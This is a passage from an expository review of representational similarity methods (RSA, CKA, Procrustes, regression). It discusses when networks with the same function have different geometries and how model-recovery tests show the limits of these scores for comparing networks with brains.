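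Braun and colleagues then took random walks along the equivalent solutions, changing the weights but not the function. The RSA score fluctuated unpredictably whenever a comparison included a least-squares solution, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant, but a minimum representation-norm solution and a minimum weight-norm solution did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function. The accuracy of linear regression from one hidden layer to another also depended mainly on the types of solution and only slightly on whether the functions matched.

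The walks show which solutions are possible, but not which ones training produces. Gradient descent does not sample equivalent solutions at random, and it may be more likely to reach the types with a unique RSM.

### Why a system might have a geometry that fits its task

Good performance on new data does not favour any particular hidden layer, because it depends only on the overall map W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>. The same is true of robustness to noise in the inputs. Braun and colleagues found that noise in the weights is different. Noise in W<sub>2</sub> multiplies the hidden responses, so large responses amplify it, and noise in W<sub>1</sub> passes through W<sub>2</sub>, so large readout weights amplify it. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error is proportional to

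$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$$

where the columns of X are the training inputs. Minimum representation-norm solutions are exactly the ones that make this sum as small as possible. In the example of red and green, the squared weights add up to 4 if neither hidden unit is scaled, and to 9 + 1 + 1/9 + 1, or about 11.1, if the network triples the red response.

Synapses are noisy, and many training methods favour small weights, so both brains and artificial networks may tend towards solutions of this kind. Braun and colleagues suggest this as one reason different systems often have similar representations. If they are right, a high RSA score may partly reflect a shared need for robustness. To confirm that a brain area has such a solution, an experimenter would need to know the area's outputs or synaptic weights as well as its RSM.

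A nonlinear network's geometry can also change while its function stays the same. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits. The units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. Such a network's output stays the same for every input if one adds hidden units with outgoing weights of zero, duplicates a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, or scales up a unit's incoming weights and scales down its outgoing weights by the same factor. Using changes like these, the researchers produced an RSM that no longer reflected the digit classes. The altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise was added to their weights, although duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

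Like units that nothing reads out, many neurons in a recorded brain area could have no effect on the behaviour under study and still contribute to the area's RDM.

### Symmetric stimuli

The previous examples used changes chosen freely to alter the geometry. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth asked whether the RSM can vary even when the only change allowed is to shift a code along a symmetry of the stimuli. Their ring of four units with a common offset φ, used earlier as an example of aliasing, also shows that codes with different RSMs can have the same function.

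Let θ be the direction of the stimulus. The units with preferred directions φ and φ + 180° respond with the positive and negative parts of cos(θ − φ), so subtracting the second response from the first gives cos(θ − φ). The other two units give sin(θ − φ) in the same way. Rotating the vector (cos(θ − φ), sin(θ − φ)) by φ gives (cos θ, sin θ), so a linear readout can recover the direction exactly for any offset φ.

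The RSM still depends on the offset, φ. For the four stimuli 90° apart, the inner product between neighbouring responses is sin φ cos φ. This is 0 at an offset of 0°, where each stimulus activates one unit, and rises to 0.5 at 45°, where each stimulus activates two units equally. Linear CKA between the two codes is 0.82 on the four stimuli and 0.94 over all directions on the circle, so testing every direction reduces the difference but does not remove it.

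Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth proved a general version of this result. Suppose that a transformation, such as a rotation, leaves the distribution of stimuli unchanged, and that the task has the same symmetry, so that rotating the stimulus rotates the correct answer. Shifting both the code and the readout by that transformation then leaves the average error unchanged. This also holds for noisy codes if the noise depends on the stimulus only through the noiseless response. "Function" here means average performance on tasks with this symmetry, so errors on individual stimuli can still change. For example, if a code makes its largest errors at 10°, shifting it by 30° moves those errors to 40°. A task in which upright has a special meaning breaks the symmetry, and the offset may then affect performance.

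The effect shrinks as more units cover the circle. If each unit still responds to half the circle and the number of units n is a multiple of four, the normalised similarity between two stimuli 90° apart varies with the offset over a range of (2/n)tan(π/n). The range is 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. Narrower tuning increases the effect again, so it is not necessarily small in a large brain area. Training can also reduce the effective number of units. In one simulation, the 15 units of a network gradually aligned with four directions, and in another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four units.

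The researchers also trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. They used the rotations to which each network's units responded to estimate that network's offset. Among networks with 15 active units, CKA between two networks was lower when their offsets were further apart (r = −0.91). Reconstruction error was not detectably correlated with offset (r = 0.03). The networks reconstructed the images about equally well, so differences in CKA between them were poor evidence of differences in function.

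The autoencoders' inputs included every rotation equally often, but rotations are rarely so evenly distributed in photographs or natural scenes. The RSMs of three standard image-recognition networks also changed with image rotation. However, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth did not show that the rotated codes were functionally equivalent, and recognition of natural objects probably depends on orientation. They also point out that sensitivity to the offset can be useful. An experimenter testing whether each neuron responds to one stimulus or to a mixture would want a measure that distinguishes offsets of 0° and 45°. Someone interested only in function would need a measure that ignores the symmetry, and designing one generally requires knowing the symmetry.

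### Simple features that dominate the distances

RSA can also mislead because some features dominate the distances, as happened in the networks that learned to output both a single bit and whether a sum was odd or even. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature, the single bit, explained over half the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard feature, whether the sum was odd or even, explained only about 5%.

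The hard feature was still essential to the computation. In the original experiments, Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted the average difference between responses with a feature present and with it absent. Doing this for either feature flipped the network's answers about that feature, and only extremely large changes affected its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one because it accounted for less of the variance.

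They then computed RSA scores between networks trained on different pairs of features, with five networks for each pair. In some cases, two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums were less similar to each other than to networks that computed only single bits. Networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked much like networks trained on the easy feature alone, and very unlike networks trained on the hard feature alone. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance gave qualitatively similar results.

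This is partly because networks learn easy features first, and features learned early tend to take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Hard features can also have several unrelated geometries, as XOR does in networks D and E. Two networks that compute the same hard feature may therefore represent it differently, whereas any simple representation of a single bit is a linear transformation of any other.

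The direction of the bias is hard to predict for a new system. In image classifiers without residual connections, which let information skip layers, colour accounted for more variance than shape. In residual networks trained on the same images, the reverse was true, although they also learned colour more easily. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that the largest differences in a brain area's responses reflect the features that are easiest for it to learn.

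These results also make the noise ceiling harder to interpret, because agreement between subjects may not reflect features that every subject computes but each represents differently. In one comparison by Lampinen and colleagues, networks trained only on easy features resembled networks trained on hard features more closely than the hard-feature networks resembled one another. An experimenter who treated agreement among the hard-feature networks as the best possible score would conclude that the easy-feature networks were excellent models of them, even though the easy-feature networks could not do the hard tasks.

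Adding more randomly chosen stimuli does not help, because each feature's share of the variance stays the same. In the earlier calculation with unrelated hard features, holding the easy feature constant across stimuli would lower the correlation from 0.99 to 0, but the experimenter would have to know which feature to hold constant.

Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, as an extreme example of a computation with an unrecognisable geometry. For example, a toy cipher that allows multiplication replaces each whole number from 0 to 32 with the remainder when its cube is divided by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 8 × 31 = 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33, and 17 is the encrypted form of 2 × 4 = 8. But the cipher scrambles the distances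 between numbers, so the neighbours 2 and 3 become 8 and 27, while 3 and 5 become 27 and 26.

Fully homomorphic schemes can carry out any combination of additions and multiplications in this way. A system using one could follow the same steps as an unencrypted system but have an entirely different RDM at every step. Nobody has suggested that brains work like this, and such encryption is too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficient computation may be one reason real systems use simpler and more similar formats.

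### When similar representations support the same tasks

Some theorems connect similarity with function, but their definitions of both terms differ. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the correct answer that the other lacks, and representationally similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. Under these definitions, representational similarity implies functional similarity for any task whose correct answer depends only on the input.

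"Function" here means what a good enough readout could extract, not what the system outputs. Network D and the network that computes OR count as functionally similar for every task because they have the same hidden layer. Networks D and E are functionally similar for XOR but not representationally similar, because D's hidden layer cannot distinguish 01 from 10 and E's cannot distinguish 00 from 11.

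Real readouts have limits, so the paper also proves a version in which only certain maps count, such as linear ones. This version assumes that the systems respond without noise and that applying two permitted maps in succession gives another permitted map. Two representations are then similar if permitted maps can reconstruct each perfectly from the other. The practical score is the proportion of variance that such a map can reconstruct in the worse direction.

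CKA and RSA scores between fully connected image classifiers closely tracked this reconstruction score (R² = 0.94 and 0.91) when the maps were limited to approximate rotations and changes of scale. CKA and RSA are therefore useful proxies for the reconstruction score, but the theorem does not apply to them.

The premise requires perfect reconstruction for every input, so no finite stimulus set can confirm it. With a flexible map, success on the tested stimuli may mean very little. If a system's responses to N stimuli are linearly independent, a linear map can use them to reconstruct any other system's responses to the same stimuli. An experimenter can instead fit the map on some stimuli and test it on others, which estimates the average error over the stimulus population.

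A small average reconstruction error does not rule out a functional difference either. If a hard feature accounts for 5% of the variance in one representation, a second could reconstruct the other 95% and contain no information about that feature. Readout accuracy on a specific task is more direct evidence about that task, and it also applies to coarser versions of the task. For example, two representations that are functionally similar for the 100 categories of the image collection CIFAR-100 are also functionally similar for its 20 broader groups, but the reverse need not hold.

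### When equal outputs imply similar representations

A theorem about a large family of classifiers and language models goes in the opposite direction, from outputs to representations. Each model in the family maps an input x to a vector f(x) in its last hidden layer and has a vector g(y) for each possible label or next word y. It assigns y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)).

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a known result about this family. If two models with M-dimensional hidden layers give every label the same probability for every input, their hidden layers differ only by an invertible linear transformation. The proof compares each label with a reference label y<sub>0</sub>:

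$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$$

For M labels other than y<sub>0</sub>, we can put the differences g(y) − g(y<sub>0</sub>) into the columns of a matrix L, so that the log ratios are Lᵀf(x). If a second model has the same probabilities, then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If L is invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x), which is a linear function of f′(x). The theorem therefore requires at least M + 1 labels with sufficiently varied vectors, and hidden responses that span all M dimensions. Language models usually have enough labels. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 possible next tokens and at most a few thousand hidden dimensions.

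In this theorem, "function" means the probability of every label for every input, which is much more than accuracy. Having the same function does not guarantee a high RSA score, because the linear transformation can stretch some directions more than others, as in the two networks that report red and green. Such stretching can change both RSA and CKA scores.

Two trained models never have exactly the same probabilities, so it matters whether models with similar probabilities also have similar hidden layers. The usual measure of closeness between distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are equal and is closely related to the loss that classifiers minimise in training. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have hidden layers that are far from linearly related.

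Their construction groups the hidden responses into one cluster per label, then rearranges the clusters so that different labels are neighbours in the two models. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more confident, until they give nearly all the probability to the same label for any given input. In one simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the two models from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between their hidden layers, which is 1 when the layers are linearly equivalent, never rose above 0.001.

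This is possible because the KL divergence gives almost no weight to very unlikely labels. If both models give "dog" nearly all the probability for a picture, the divergence hardly depends on whether "truck" or "ship" is the least likely label. But the position of the response in the hidden layer depends on the ratios between all the label probabilities, including those of very unlikely labels.

Something similar happened in ordinary training. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional hidden layers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. The KL divergence between their output distributions was above 1.1, so the classifiers performed similarly but did not have nearly identical outputs.

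### Matching the unlikely answers too

The unlikely answers matter more in a measure based on logits, the values f(x)·g(y) from which a model calculates its probabilities. The logit distance d is the square root of the average squared distance between two models' logit vectors, after centring each vector to average zero. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that

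$$\text{mean canonical correlation}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

where m is the dimension of the hidden layer and μ<sub>m</sub> is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's logits. A small logit distance therefore guarantees linear similarity, provided the logits vary enough in every direction that the hidden layer can use.

A small KL divergence also guarantees a small logit distance if every label's probability always stays at or above some minimum τ, but the guarantee is very weak. The squared logit distance can be as large as 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 possible next words, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

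The difference has practical effects in distillation, which trains a student network to copy a teacher's outputs. In one experiment, Nielsen and colleagues used pictures of birds labelled with both a species and an attribute, such as crest colour. They trained the teacher on both labels and the students only on the teacher's species outputs. They tested how well a linear readout could recover the attribute from each hidden layer.

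| Network | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained to reduce KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained to reduce squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The student trained with KL divergence identified species slightly better than the teacher did, but its hidden layer had lost almost all the linearly readable information about attributes. Chance was about 0.03. Equal accuracy on one task was therefore very weak evidence that the two networks represented other features the same way.

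For two artificial networks, an experimenter can estimate the logit distance from a random sample of inputs, because the distance is an average. The bound is harder to use, because the covariance matrix estimated from N inputs has at most N − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. With 92 inputs and a hidden layer of 92 or more dimensions, the estimate of μ<sub>m</sub> is therefore zero and the bound gives no information. Comparisons with brains are harder still, because a person's choices show which answers they consider likely but hardly reveal the relative probabilities of answers they would almost never give. The theorems also cover only the last hidden layer, whereas studies of the brain usually compare many layers.

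### Hard tasks and economical networks

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) tries to extend such results to earlier layers. It starts from the contravariance principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that solve the same hard task are more likely to be alike.

They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activity into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual units match, apart from their order and possibly their scale. They prove that weak alignment at two successive layers forces strong alignment at the earlier one, for every unit whose nonlinearity the task uses. A ReLU has a kink where its input crosses zero. If the next layer uses the unit, the kink affects that layer's activity, and a linear map cannot remove or move it. The kinks of the two networks must therefore coincide.

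Yamins and Nayebi define a task's difficulty as the fewest units a network of a given architecture must use to solve it. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 60, then by the theorem at least 60% of the units match.

A second theorem assumes alignment only at the last layer compared. If two networks are weakly aligned there, and neither has redundant units in the layers before it, their units match throughout those earlier layers. The exceptions have measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never produce one. Both theorems also have approximate versions for networks that are only nearly aligned. "Function" here means the activity of the final layer over the whole domain of the task, up to a linear map.

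Testing a finite set of inputs cannot establish that premise. A network could compute XOR as |b<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>2</sub>|, or as b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub> minus twice the positive part of b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub> − 1. The two formulas agree on all four pairs of bits but give 0 and 1, respectively, at (½, ½). If the domain is only the four pairs of bits, the formulas define the same function, but the hidden units of networks that compute them need not match. The argument from kinks requires inputs that vary continuously across each unit's threshold.

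Even when the theorems apply, RSA scores can be low because two networks may have the same distinct units but different numbers of copies of each. Nine copies of a red unit have the same effect on squared distances as one red unit with three times the response, so copying alone could reduce the score between the two colour networks to 0.22. Yamins and Nayebi show that an RSM is the sum of a core, which depends on the task, and a remainder, which comes from such irrelevant differences and can dominate the comparison. They propose ways to remove the remainder, after which the cores of two aligned networks should agree.

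In this framework, near-perfect linear CKA is more informative than a low score. It implies that rotating and rescaling one layer nearly aligns it with the other, which is a form of weak alignment. If this holds over the whole domain at two successive layers, and the task is hard enough, many individual units must also match. The CKA of 0.6 between V1 recordings from two monkeys is far below the near-perfect score this requires.

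Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similarity between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for economical solutions to hard tasks. The weakest assumption in applying this to real systems is that they are economical. Modern networks usually have far more units than their tasks require, and nobody knows how many a brain area needs for object recognition or language. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether brains meet this condition, and whether learning leads networks to the exceptional weights for which the second theorem fails.

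## Tests that hide a known system among candidates

To find out how often similarity scores are misleading, researchers can apply them to a system they already know. They treat an artificial network as if it were a brain, score a list of candidate networks against it, and check whether the right candidate comes first.

### How model recovery works

In a model recovery test, the experimenter picks one candidate from a list to be the true system and generates responses from it. The experimenter then scores every candidate, including the true one, against those responses, and repeats this with each candidate as the true system. Recovery accuracy is the proportion of runs in which the true system scores highest. With 20 candidates, guessing would give an accuracy of 5%.

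Kornblith and colleagues ran an early version of this test with layers as the candidates. They compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, so each layer of one network had a known counterpart in the other. CKA found the counterparts, but linear regression and canonical correlation did not. Avitan and Golan (2025) point out in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* that Kornblith and colleagues did not crossvalidate regression and canonical correlation, which are flexible measures and may have failed because they overfitted.

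Model recovery is an optimistic test because the true system is on the list. In a real study of the brain, every candidate is wrong to some degree, but one still ranks first. In the earlier example of a brain area with frequency 1, model P (frequency 5) beat the nearly correct model Q on four directions. If the list had included a model with frequency 1, it would have tied with P, and the experimenter would have seen that the four directions could not separate them. Without the true model on the list, no tie reveals this problem. Avitan and Golan therefore describe recovery from a closed list as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable comparison.

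Recovery accuracy also depends on the other candidates. It may be low if the list contains near-duplicates, even though confusing them hardly matters. High accuracy among very different candidates does not show that the score could separate similar ones.

### Six architectures in place of a brain

Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung tested image-recognition networks in *System identification of neural systems*. They had noticed that networks with very different architectures got almost the same regression scores on Brain-Score, with a standard deviation across networks below 0.03 for the visual areas V2, V4 and IT. Either the architectures were equally good models of these areas, or the scores were not sensitive enough to distinguish them.

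The researchers used each of six networks in turn as the target, in place of the brain. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. CORnet-S has recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, which uses attention to combine information from distant parts of an image. MLP-Mixer-B/16 alternates between mixing information across image patches and across features. The matching candidate had the same architecture and training images as the target but different starting weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where it was an exact copy.

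Conditions were much better than in a brain experiment. The responses contained no noise, the stimuli were 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects, and the researchers sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. They estimate that sampling as sparsely as typical brain recordings do would give 1 to 200 units per layer.

With CKA, the matching candidate scored highest for every target tested. Some other candidates scored nearly as high, even when the matching candidate was an exact copy of the target. The margins were larger when the comparison used all the target's units instead of a sample.

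They used linear regression to predict each target unit's responses from a candidate's layer, and scored the candidate by the median correlation between predicted and actual responses. The correct architecture scored highest for most target layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In one case, the recurrent CORnet-S was the best match for ResNet18, so an experimenter who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 has recurrent connections.

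AlexNet also predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better. A network with the right architecture might therefore predict the recordings no better than AlexNet does.

### The identifiability index and the choice of images

Han and colleagues summarised how clearly a score favours the right architecture with an identifiability index:

$$\text{index}=\frac{s_{\text{match}}-\bar{s}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{match}}+\bar{s}_{\text{other}}}$$

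Here s<sub>match</sub> is the matching candidate's score and s̄<sub>other</sub> is the average score of the others. If the match scores 0.9 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2. It is 0 when the match scores no higher than the average of the others.

The index can be positive even when a wrong candidate scores highest. If the match scores 0.80, one rival scores 0.82 and the other four score 0.50, the index is 0.17, but an experimenter would choose the rival. The index also depends on the general level of the scores. A lead of 0.1 gives an index of 0.06 when the scores are 0.9 and 0.8, but 0.2 when they are 0.3 and 0.2.

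The researchers calculated the index for four sets of images: the 3,200 synthetic objects, 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, 3,000 images from the web collection LAION, and 135 images of textures and noise. The textures and noise, which Brain-Score uses to compare models of the early visual areas V1 and V2, gave the lowest index for every target, even in early layers. LAION images often gave a higher index than ImageNet photographs, although the targets had trained on ImageNet. The index increased with depth in the network.

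Han and colleagues recommend more natural stimuli based on these results, but the least natural set was also by far the smallest, so the experiment can't show whether the kind of image or the number of images caused the difference. A small set could lower the index by itself, because plain CKA gives unrelated systems high scores when there are few stimuli. For random, independent responses from 3,000 target units and a much larger candidate layer, CKA averages about 0.98 with 135 images and 0.71 with 3,000 images. The bias is smaller for real networks, whose units are correlated. Repeating the test with 135 photographs from ImageNet would show how much of the difference comes from the number of images.

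### Convolution or attention

A neuroscientist is more likely to ask whether the brain uses something like attention than whether it matches a specific model such as ViT-B/32. Han and colleagues therefore tested whether the scores could identify a target's broad type of architecture when its exact architecture was not among the candidates. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, using ImageNet photographs. The table gives the number of target layers for which the two types' average scores did not differ significantly.

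| Target | Type | CKA | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Convolutional | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 | Convolutional | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 7 | 1 |

The failure was partial, since other layers showed a significant difference. But the scores of individual networks overlapped in almost all layers, so someone who compared one convolutional network and one transformer with the target could easily pick the wrong type, depending on which two they chose.

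Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) later reported more encouraging results in *Measuring the Measures*. They compared 35 vision networks from six families, which differed in architecture or in whether training used labels. They calculated d′, the number of standard deviations by which scores within a family exceeded scores between families. RSA separated the families best (d′ = 3.95) and linear regression did worst (d′ = 2.02). A pair of networks from the same family had a higher RSA score than a pair from different families about 93% of the time.

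The two studies are compatible. Wu and colleagues compared only the layer just before the classifier, and the identifiability index was also higher in later layers. Their network families also included close variants, such as VGG with and without one type of normalisation, which makes high within-family scores easier to obtain. They acknowledge that they assumed networks from the same family should be more alike, although networks from different families may converge.

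That assumption limits what either study can show about function. All six networks in the first study had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and they may compute similar functions in different ways. If so, a score that failed to separate them would still be a reasonable guide to function, though a poor one to architecture.

Brain areas can also serve as the known systems. Avitan and Golan note that RSA without fitted weights recovered the right cortical area in Schütt and colleagues' resampled fMRI and mouse data. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) tested whether similarity measures could match the same region across subjects while separating different regions. Measures that preserve geometry, or the tuning of individual units, did this more reliably than linear regression. These results support RSA on noisy data,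 but two cortical areas may differ much more than two good models of the same area.

### Recovery from noisy judgements

Avitan and Golan added realistic noise by simulating people's judgements instead of neural responses. They started from a dataset of about 4.5 million human choices. On each trial, a participant saw three of 1,854 photographs of objects and picked the odd one out.

To predict these choices, the researchers multiplied a network's response matrix X by a fitted matrix W and computed the similarity matrix S = XWWᵀXᵀ. The model's probability of choosing picture a from a, b and c depends on how similar the other two are:

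$$P(a)=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

Suppose the dog and the cat have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 1 with the cup. With T = 1, the model picks the cup 58% of the time, and a larger T makes its choices more random. The researchers set T so that each model's choices were as variable as people's. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 67.8% of the time.

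The researchers fitted 20 vision networks to the human choices and used each one in turn to generate artificial choices. They then returned all 20 networks to their original responses, fitted a new W for each, and compared how well the networks predicted the artificial choices on photographs not used for fitting. They ran 600 simulations for each of 18 amounts of data.

With a few thousand choices for fitting, the true network ranked first less than 20% of the time. With 100,000 choices, it ranked first in fewer than half of the simulations, and with 4.2 million, accuracy was still below 80%. A version of CLIP trained on images with captions often ranked first when another network had generated the data.

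The number of fitted weights did not explain the errors. Recovery was no better when the researchers reduced every network to 500 features. Adding ten more networks lowered recovery to about 70%. In this larger set, even the broad type of the true network could not be identified reliably. With 4.2 million choices, the winner had the right type of training 73.7% of the time and the right type of architecture 70.3% of the time.

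Fitting made the networks more alike. The correlations between their RDMs were typically 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting and much higher afterwards. The networks that fitting changed most were the hardest to recover, because other networks could often predict their artificial choices better than they could themselves. One likely reason is that the fitting procedure penalises large changes to a network's geometry. A network that needed a large change to match people would need it again to match its own artificial choices, while a network that already resembled people would not.

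The flexibility that causes these errors also improves prediction. Without fitting, the 20 networks predicted 43% of human choices on average, compared with 33% for guessing. Fitting a full matrix W raised the average to 55% but shrank the gap between the best and worst networks from 17 percentage points to 9. When Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with less flexible fitting, or none, the true network was easier to recover but predictions were less accurate.

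An ordinary RSA score avoids this problem because it involves no fitted weights, but the problem can affect studies that reweight a network's features before comparing it with a brain. The researchers caution that their results do not show how serious the problem is for neural data, which record many continuous responses at once instead of one choice among three.

### Testing scores against behaviour

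Tests of function need a different standard of success from tests of architecture. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network does, but not to other changes. They tested whether measures detected the removal of important directions from the responses, were unaffected by differences due only to random starting weights, and tracked differences in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data. The Procrustes distance, one of the shape distances described earlier, did consistently well, while CKA and canonical correlation often did poorly.

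CKA can stay high after large changes to a network's responses because it squares the variance along each direction. Suppose one direction carries half the variance and 50 others carry 1% each. Deleting all 50 removes half the variance, but CKA between the original and altered responses is still √(0.25/0.255), or 0.99. Procrustes similarity, the cosine between the two sets of responses after the best rotation, falls to √0.5, or 0.71. CKA would stay at 0.99 even if the network's decisions depended on the 50 deleted directions.

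Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, made a broader comparison of 19 vision networks, some untrained, using 20 sets of images that included sketches, silhouettes, distorted photographs, flowers and faces. For each network and image set, they trained a linear readout to classify the images and recorded its decisions on new images. They then checked whether pairs of networks with similar responses also made similar decisions. The table compares their results with the family separation that Wu and colleagues measured.

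| Measure | Correlation with similarity of behaviour | Separation of families (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 | 3.03 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | – |
| RSA | 0.53 | 3.95 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 | 2.02 |
| Canonical correlation | 0.22 | – |

RSA separated families better than the other measures tested, but it tracked behaviour less well than Procrustes and CKA. One reason may be that architecture had little effect on behaviour. The behavioural measures separated trained networks from untrained ones with an average d′ of at least 1.68, but their best average d′ for separating convolutional networks from transformers was 0.61. A measure very sensitive to architecture may therefore pick up differences that do not matter for behaviour.

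A correlation of 0.53 accounts for only about 28% of the variation in behavioural similarity, and even that may overstate how well RSA performs. The decisions came from linear readouts of the same responses that the measures compared, and an RSM determines much of what a linear readout can do. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of readout could give different results. Including untrained networks also makes the test easier, because they differ from trained ones in both responses and behaviour.

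*Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* avoids the first difficulty by using the rest of the network as the readout. The study removed groups of units and observed how the network's own performance changed. All the similarity measures it tested were more sensitive to changes in what a linear decoder could extract than to changes in the network's performance. Results based on added linear readouts therefore probably overstate how well the measures track the information a network uses.

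### Networks with the same training and different behaviour

Braun and colleagues showed that linear networks can compute the same function with very different hidden layers, but they did not show that training produces such networks. In *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that it can. They trained linear networks on the same task until all had learned it, and whether the networks' RSMs were alike depended on the size of the starting weights.

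The opposite error also occurred in wide networks trained on two different tasks. Their RSMs differed if the starting weights were small but were similar if the weights were large. A wide network with large starting weights can learn a task while barely changing its hidden layer, so its RSM reflects the stimuli more than the task. The researchers also trained nonlinear networks to compute XOR. The RSA score between networks that computed the same function rose and fell with the size of the starting weights and the number of hidden units. An experimenter who doesn't know how a system learned could therefore misread both high and low scores.

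In the experiments in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, many pairs of networks with low representational similarity had similar accuracy, so low scores were also weak evidence of different function.

Models that are equally accurate on familiar inputs can differ on unfamiliar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in strings of brackets. After "([]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")", because the square brackets are already closed. The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep.

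The researchers trained three networks of each width, with different starting weights, and tested them on two kinds of new string. All the networks eventually predicted closing brackets almost perfectly in strings with unfamiliar arrangements of brackets at familiar depths. Their accuracy varied on strings with deeper nesting than any training string.

For each width, the researchers compared the networks' internal responses in the part of the second layer that finds the matching opening bracket. CKA rose with width, so the widest networks looked most alike, but they agreed least often about which bracket should come next in unfamiliar strings. Testing more familiar strings would have revealed little, because networks that are nearly perfect on them must give nearly the same answers.

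The choice of layer also mattered. On the deeply nested strings, CKA for the output of the second layer's feedforward part followed the agreement between predictions more closely. Friedman and colleagues knew which predictions to compare it with, but an experimenter with only the recorded responses could not have known which part of the network to trust.

### What more stimuli can change

More stimuli make the choice between two candidates more certain, but not always more correct. If the experimenter draws N stimuli at random, chance variation in the difference between the candidates' scores shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Suppose the true system has the higher score over the whole population of stimuli and outscores a rival in 75% of experiments with 92 stimuli. With 368 stimuli, it would do so in about 91% of experiments. But if the rival has the higher score over the population,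 the same increase could lower the chance of a correct choice from 25% to about 9%.

Both situations seem to have occurred in the simulated judgements. Recovery improved greatly as the number of choices grew from thousands to millions. But even with 4.2 million choices, four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on data they had generated themselves. For those networks, more data of the same kind would probably have made the wrong answer more certain.

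The pool stayed at 1,854 photographs, so these figures describe the number of judgements, not the number of stimuli. The comparison of 135 textures with 3,000 photographs changed the kind of image as well as the number. Neither experiment gives a recovery rate for 92 pictures or shows how many pictures would be enough.

The evidence about measures is more consistent. CKA identified the six architectures more reliably than regression did, and RSA, CKA and Procrustes all tracked behaviour better than regression. The main exception is the test of convolution against attention, where regression failed to separate the two types in 10 target layers and CKA failed in 15. A measure that is better at identifying an exact match may be worse at recognising a system of the same type.

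The content of the stimulus set can also change which differences a score detects. *Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026) reports that when the images span many categories, CKA mostly reflects the networks' shared ability to do the task. The networks with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA scores, and they may have had little room to develop distinct representations. When the images showed only dog breeds, the differences between broad categories disappeared and the networks' disagreements became visible. A smaller set from a single category may therefore separate two good classifiers better than thousands of varied photographs.

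## Choosing stimuli that separate rival functions

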